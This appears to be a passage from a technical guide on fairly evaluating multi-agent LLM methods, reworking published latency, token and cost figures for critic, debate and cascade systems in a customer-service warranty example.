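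Two methods with the same number of calls can keep a customer waiting for very different lengths of time. A system can generate eight candidates for the same turn in parallel because none depends on another, but it can't start a revision until the draft is finished.

Cao and colleagues measured 312 milliseconds for one GPT-4o-mini call, with a standard deviation of 48. The slowest of eight parallel calls should take about 380. Scoring the candidates takes another 96, and an average of 0.7 revisions adds 218. The total is 694 milliseconds, close to the 731 they report for CascadeGuard. If the eight calls ran one after another, the total would be about 2.8 seconds.

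They give no total for the other methods, but their timings allow an estimate.

| Method | Calls per turn | Calls in sequence | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 1 | 0.3 s |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 4 | 1.2 s |
| Best-of-N | 9 | 2 | 1.1 s |
| Verification prompting | 9 | 3 | 1.0 s |
| CascadeGuard | 8.7 | 1.7 on average | 0.7 s |

Self-Refine makes fewer than half as many calls as best-of-N but takes slightly longer. Best-of-N spends most of its time on the judge, GPT-4-turbo, which takes 687 milliseconds per call. These differences matter for a telephone assistant but not for a shop that answers by email.

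### A procedure for a fair test

The following steps combine Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's checklist with the measures that matter for the spread of false claims.

1. Fix the models, the tasks, and the documents and tools. If one method may read the warranty, every method may.
2. Choose the resource to match before looking at any results, and log the others.
3. Include simple baselines: a single call, one agent with all the documents, and a plain vote over independent samples. For free-text replies, replace the vote with one call that reads all the samples and writes or selects an answer.
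4. Report accuracy, norm violations and propagation separately.
5. Repeat the test with several random seeds, and give the uncertainty.
6. Report results on dialogues that played no part in training, prompt writing or the choice of thresholds.

Budgets rarely match exactly, so it matters which method used more of the chosen resource. A method shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much. If a baseline used no more than the method and did at least as well, that rules out a gain.

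For debates, one such baseline is a vote on the agents' first answers, which needs no extra model calls because those answers already exist. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked results by Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on five first answers 74.7%. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than the vote. The silent vote in Becker and colleagues' study is the same kind of baseline, with the false passage added.

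A stricter baseline gets as many tokens as the whole debate. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, in which each agent reads the others' messages from the previous round, the equivalent number of independent samples is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the output's share of the tokens in a single call. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the extra text that agents read from each other. With three agents, two rounds and the call sizes in the CascadeGuard study ($r = 0.063$), $k$ is 6.4, so the debate should have to beat a vote among seven samples. If agents write long explanations and $r$ is 0.5, it should have to beat nine.

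Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran this test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7% and the vote 58.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. However, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of debates, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. That result is more worrying for a builder trying to limit false claims, because a unanimous group shows no disagreement that could reveal the error.

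The baseline of a single call with all the documents is easy to forget. In a second experiment, five agents each saw only some of the clues to a puzzle. Their debate was right 18.2% of the time and used 23,604 tokens, while a single call with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The puzzle was artificial and the model small, but the shop should still try putting the receipt and the warranty into one context before it builds a discussion between the agents that hold them.

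Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to favor a single agent. Agents write their messages from the context, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. This favors a single agent only if it uses a long context well. In their tests, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every reasoning budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

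#### Enough dialogues, kept apart

Repeating a test with different random seeds shows how much the model's results vary by chance, but not whether the chosen dialogues are typical. One run of 200 different dialogues is therefore more informative than ten runs of the same 20. Measuring rare events takes especially large tests. For example, a test needs about 600 independent turns per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between propagation rates of 2% and 5%. In practice it needs more, because turns from the same dialogue resemble each other.

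Training and test data should be split by underlying case. If dialogues about one tablet appear in both sets, a critic can learn that tablet's warranty and seem to have learned how to check whether claims are supported. Test data should also play no part in tuning, and Cao and colleagues' two external tests meet this requirement.

A method's cost also includes the work spent on discarded designs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. Ignoring the cost of the search produced a false finding of improvement 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that accounted for it.

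### Reworking CascadeGuard's costs

Cao and colleagues report the average number of tokens each method uses per turn. Dividing a method's average by 1,966, the number of tokens a single call uses, gives the number of single calls that would use the same number of tokens.

| Method | Calls reported | Tokens reported | Calls covered | Tokens with every call counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.0 | 1,966 | 1.0 | 1,966 |
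| Self-Refine | 4.0 | 7,864 | 4.0 | 7,864 |
| Best-of-N | 9.0 | 15,728 | 8.0 | 17,694 |
| Verification prompting | 9.0 | 17,700 | 9.0 | 17,694 |
| Usefulness critic only | 8.9 | 15,681 | 8.0 | 17,497 |
| CascadeGuard | 8.7 | 15,630 | 8.0 | 17,104 |

The token totals for the three methods that generate eight candidates cover about eight calls each, so they appear to omit the judge's call and the revisions. Verification prompting's total includes all nine of its calls. Cao and colleagues report that CascadeGuard uses about 12% fewer tokens than verification prompting. Counting the revisions at the single-call rate reduces the difference to about 3%, or 590 tokens per turn. Even that difference is uncertain, because the two published totals have standard errors of 418 and 512 tokens.

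The last column is approximate. The published input and output are exactly four times those of a single call for Self-Refine and eight times for best-of-N. A model that revises a draft must read both the draft and the conversation, so its input should be longer. Cao and colleagues probably multiplied the size of one call instead of measuring each method.

Another error in the prices works against CascadeGuard. The cost table applies GPT-4o-mini's prices to everything, but Best-of-N uses GPT-4-turbo as its judge. The judge reads the conversation and eight replies, about 2,800 tokens. At seven times GPT-4o-mini's price, that one call would cost more than all eight candidates. GPT-4-turbo's list price was well above that multiple, so Best-of-N was much more expensive than the published $2.81 per thousand turns.

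Self-Refine had only four calls, so this comparison isn't matched either. It came within about two points of verification prompting's actionable accuracy on Persuasion-Conflict at $1.40 per thousand turns, less than half the cost of verification prompting.

### When training the critics pays off

Training CascadeGuard's critics cost $3,732. The published running costs are $3.16 per thousand turns for verification prompting and $2.79 for CascadeGuard, a saving of $0.37. Recovering the training cost therefore takes

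$$\frac{3732}{0.37} \approx 10{,}100 \text{ thousand turns}$$

or about ten million. Cao and colleagues instead write that the training cost is comparable to 1.2 million turns of verification prompting. That is correct ($3,732 divided by $3.16), but it isn't a break-even point, because CascadeGuard also costs money to run.

Counting revisions reduces the saving to about $0.11 per thousand turns and raises the break-even point to 35 million turns. The critics also need 96 milliseconds of GPU time per turn, which the API cost excludes. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Cao and colleagues assume for training, this adds about $0.05 per thousand turns and raises the break-even point to roughly 70 million. A shop that handles 4,000 turns a day would need almost seven years to reach even the first break-even figure of ten million turns.

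Human annotators' wages make up $3,600 of the $3,732 cost, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce it. A shop that wanted critics trained on its own warranty cases would have to pay for new labels.

Saving tokens is thus a weak reason to train critics compared with preventing false promises. If each wrongly promised refund costs the shop $300, the training pays for itself once the critics prevent 13 such promises.

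### An accurate critic that made results worse

A critic can predict failures well and still do harm when used. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, mentioned in the section on separate critics, to watch an agent work and predict whether its run would fail. Its AUROC, the ranking measure from the section on discussion, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

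When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. Across the variants tested, GLM-4.7's success rate fell by up to 4 points and Qwen-3-8B's by 2 to 7.

The condition from the section on revision also applies here, with whole runs instead of drafts. If interruption corrects a share $r$ of the runs that would otherwise fail and causes failure in a share $d$ of those that would otherwise succeed, it helps only when more than $d/(r+d)$ of runs would fail without it.

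All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced began with an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent was asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted and the agent began to search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The standard warning contains only a request to reconsider and no facts, so it can't help an agent that is already right.

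A critic with a high AUROC can still interrupt too often, because AUROC measures how well it ranks examples, not how often it interrupts at the chosen threshold. In one run of 100 questions with Qwen, the critic interrupted the agent at least three times on 78 questions, and at least 36 of those would have succeeded without it, since the agent alone failed only 42. Success was 57% with no interruptions, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interruptions at the critic's average rate. Most of the drop evidently came from interrupting at all, rather than from when the critic interrupted.

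The AUROC is also less certain than 1,372 test examples would suggest, because they came from only 21 tasks. The published counts of rescued and ruined MiniMax runs are almost equal (61 and 62), which doesn't fit MiniMax's large losses, so the success rates are better evidence than the counts.

### The pilot test on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before using it. They tried this with Qwen on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Without the critic, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interruption rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so the threshold was

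$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} = 0.82$$

The pilot results supported using the critic, because 89% is above 82%. Adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% on the full set of 202 tasks.

The pilot's percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, in which 16 runs were rescued and 9 ruined. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about 11% of the time, so 50 tasks can't confirm a small benefit. They can reveal a large loss, however, since at MiniMax's rate on HotPotQA, a single run of 50 tasks would produce 13 additional failures.

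The shop could use 50 closed complaints for such a pilot. It should count both the false promises and the correct refunds that the critic prevents, because a critic that stops both may look excellent if the shop measures only how far false claims spread.

CascadeGuard chooses among finished replies, so it doesn't interrupt an agent's work. On HotPotQA, a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have added 4 to 8 points, while perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. However, choosing between runs requires completing both, so this comparison doesn't hold compute equal.

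### Spending more on doubtful turns

Many of the turns in a shop's dialogues are routine, so a system can save money by checking only the doubtful ones. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) uses a trained classifier to decide when to debate, because debating every question is expensive and can overturn correct answers. This reduced token use by up to 92% and improved accuracy by up to 13.5%.

Disagreement among samples that take little compute is an obvious sign of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 300 questions three times each and compared the majority answer with the result of a debate between two agents.

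| The three samples | Questions | Wrong votes repaired by debate | Right votes spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debating only when all three samples differed gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for always voting and 43.7% for always debating. The gain over always debating could easily be chance, but the selective method clearly used fewer model calls. It made three calls for every question and seven more for about a quarter of them, an average of 4.7 per question, while always debating took seven.

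Disagreement indicated where debate was safe but did not identify the cases that needed it. Hu and colleagues state that 66% of the cases in which debate helped had a unanimous wrong vote. Their table implies 17 of 47, or 36%, and the figure is 66% only if two-to-one votes are included. Either way, the rule misses two thirds of the cases that debate would have corrected.

A false claim in the context makes this weakness worse, because all the samples may repeat it, as at turn 3 of the warranty dialogue. In such cases, missing support is a better trigger. A turn that makes a claim about a warranty, a price or a deadline without quoting a document should get the compute-intensive check, while a greeting should not. The message filter's balanced mode uses another rule that takes little compute, verifying only agents that many others depend on.

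A common alternative is a *cascade*, in which a small model handles each request first and passes the ones it can't answer confidently to a larger model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tests letting the small model also decline to answer without consulting the larger one. Abstentions rose by 4.1% on average, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. In the shop, the small model could ask for the warranty text immediately instead of paying for a call to a larger model that also lacks the text.
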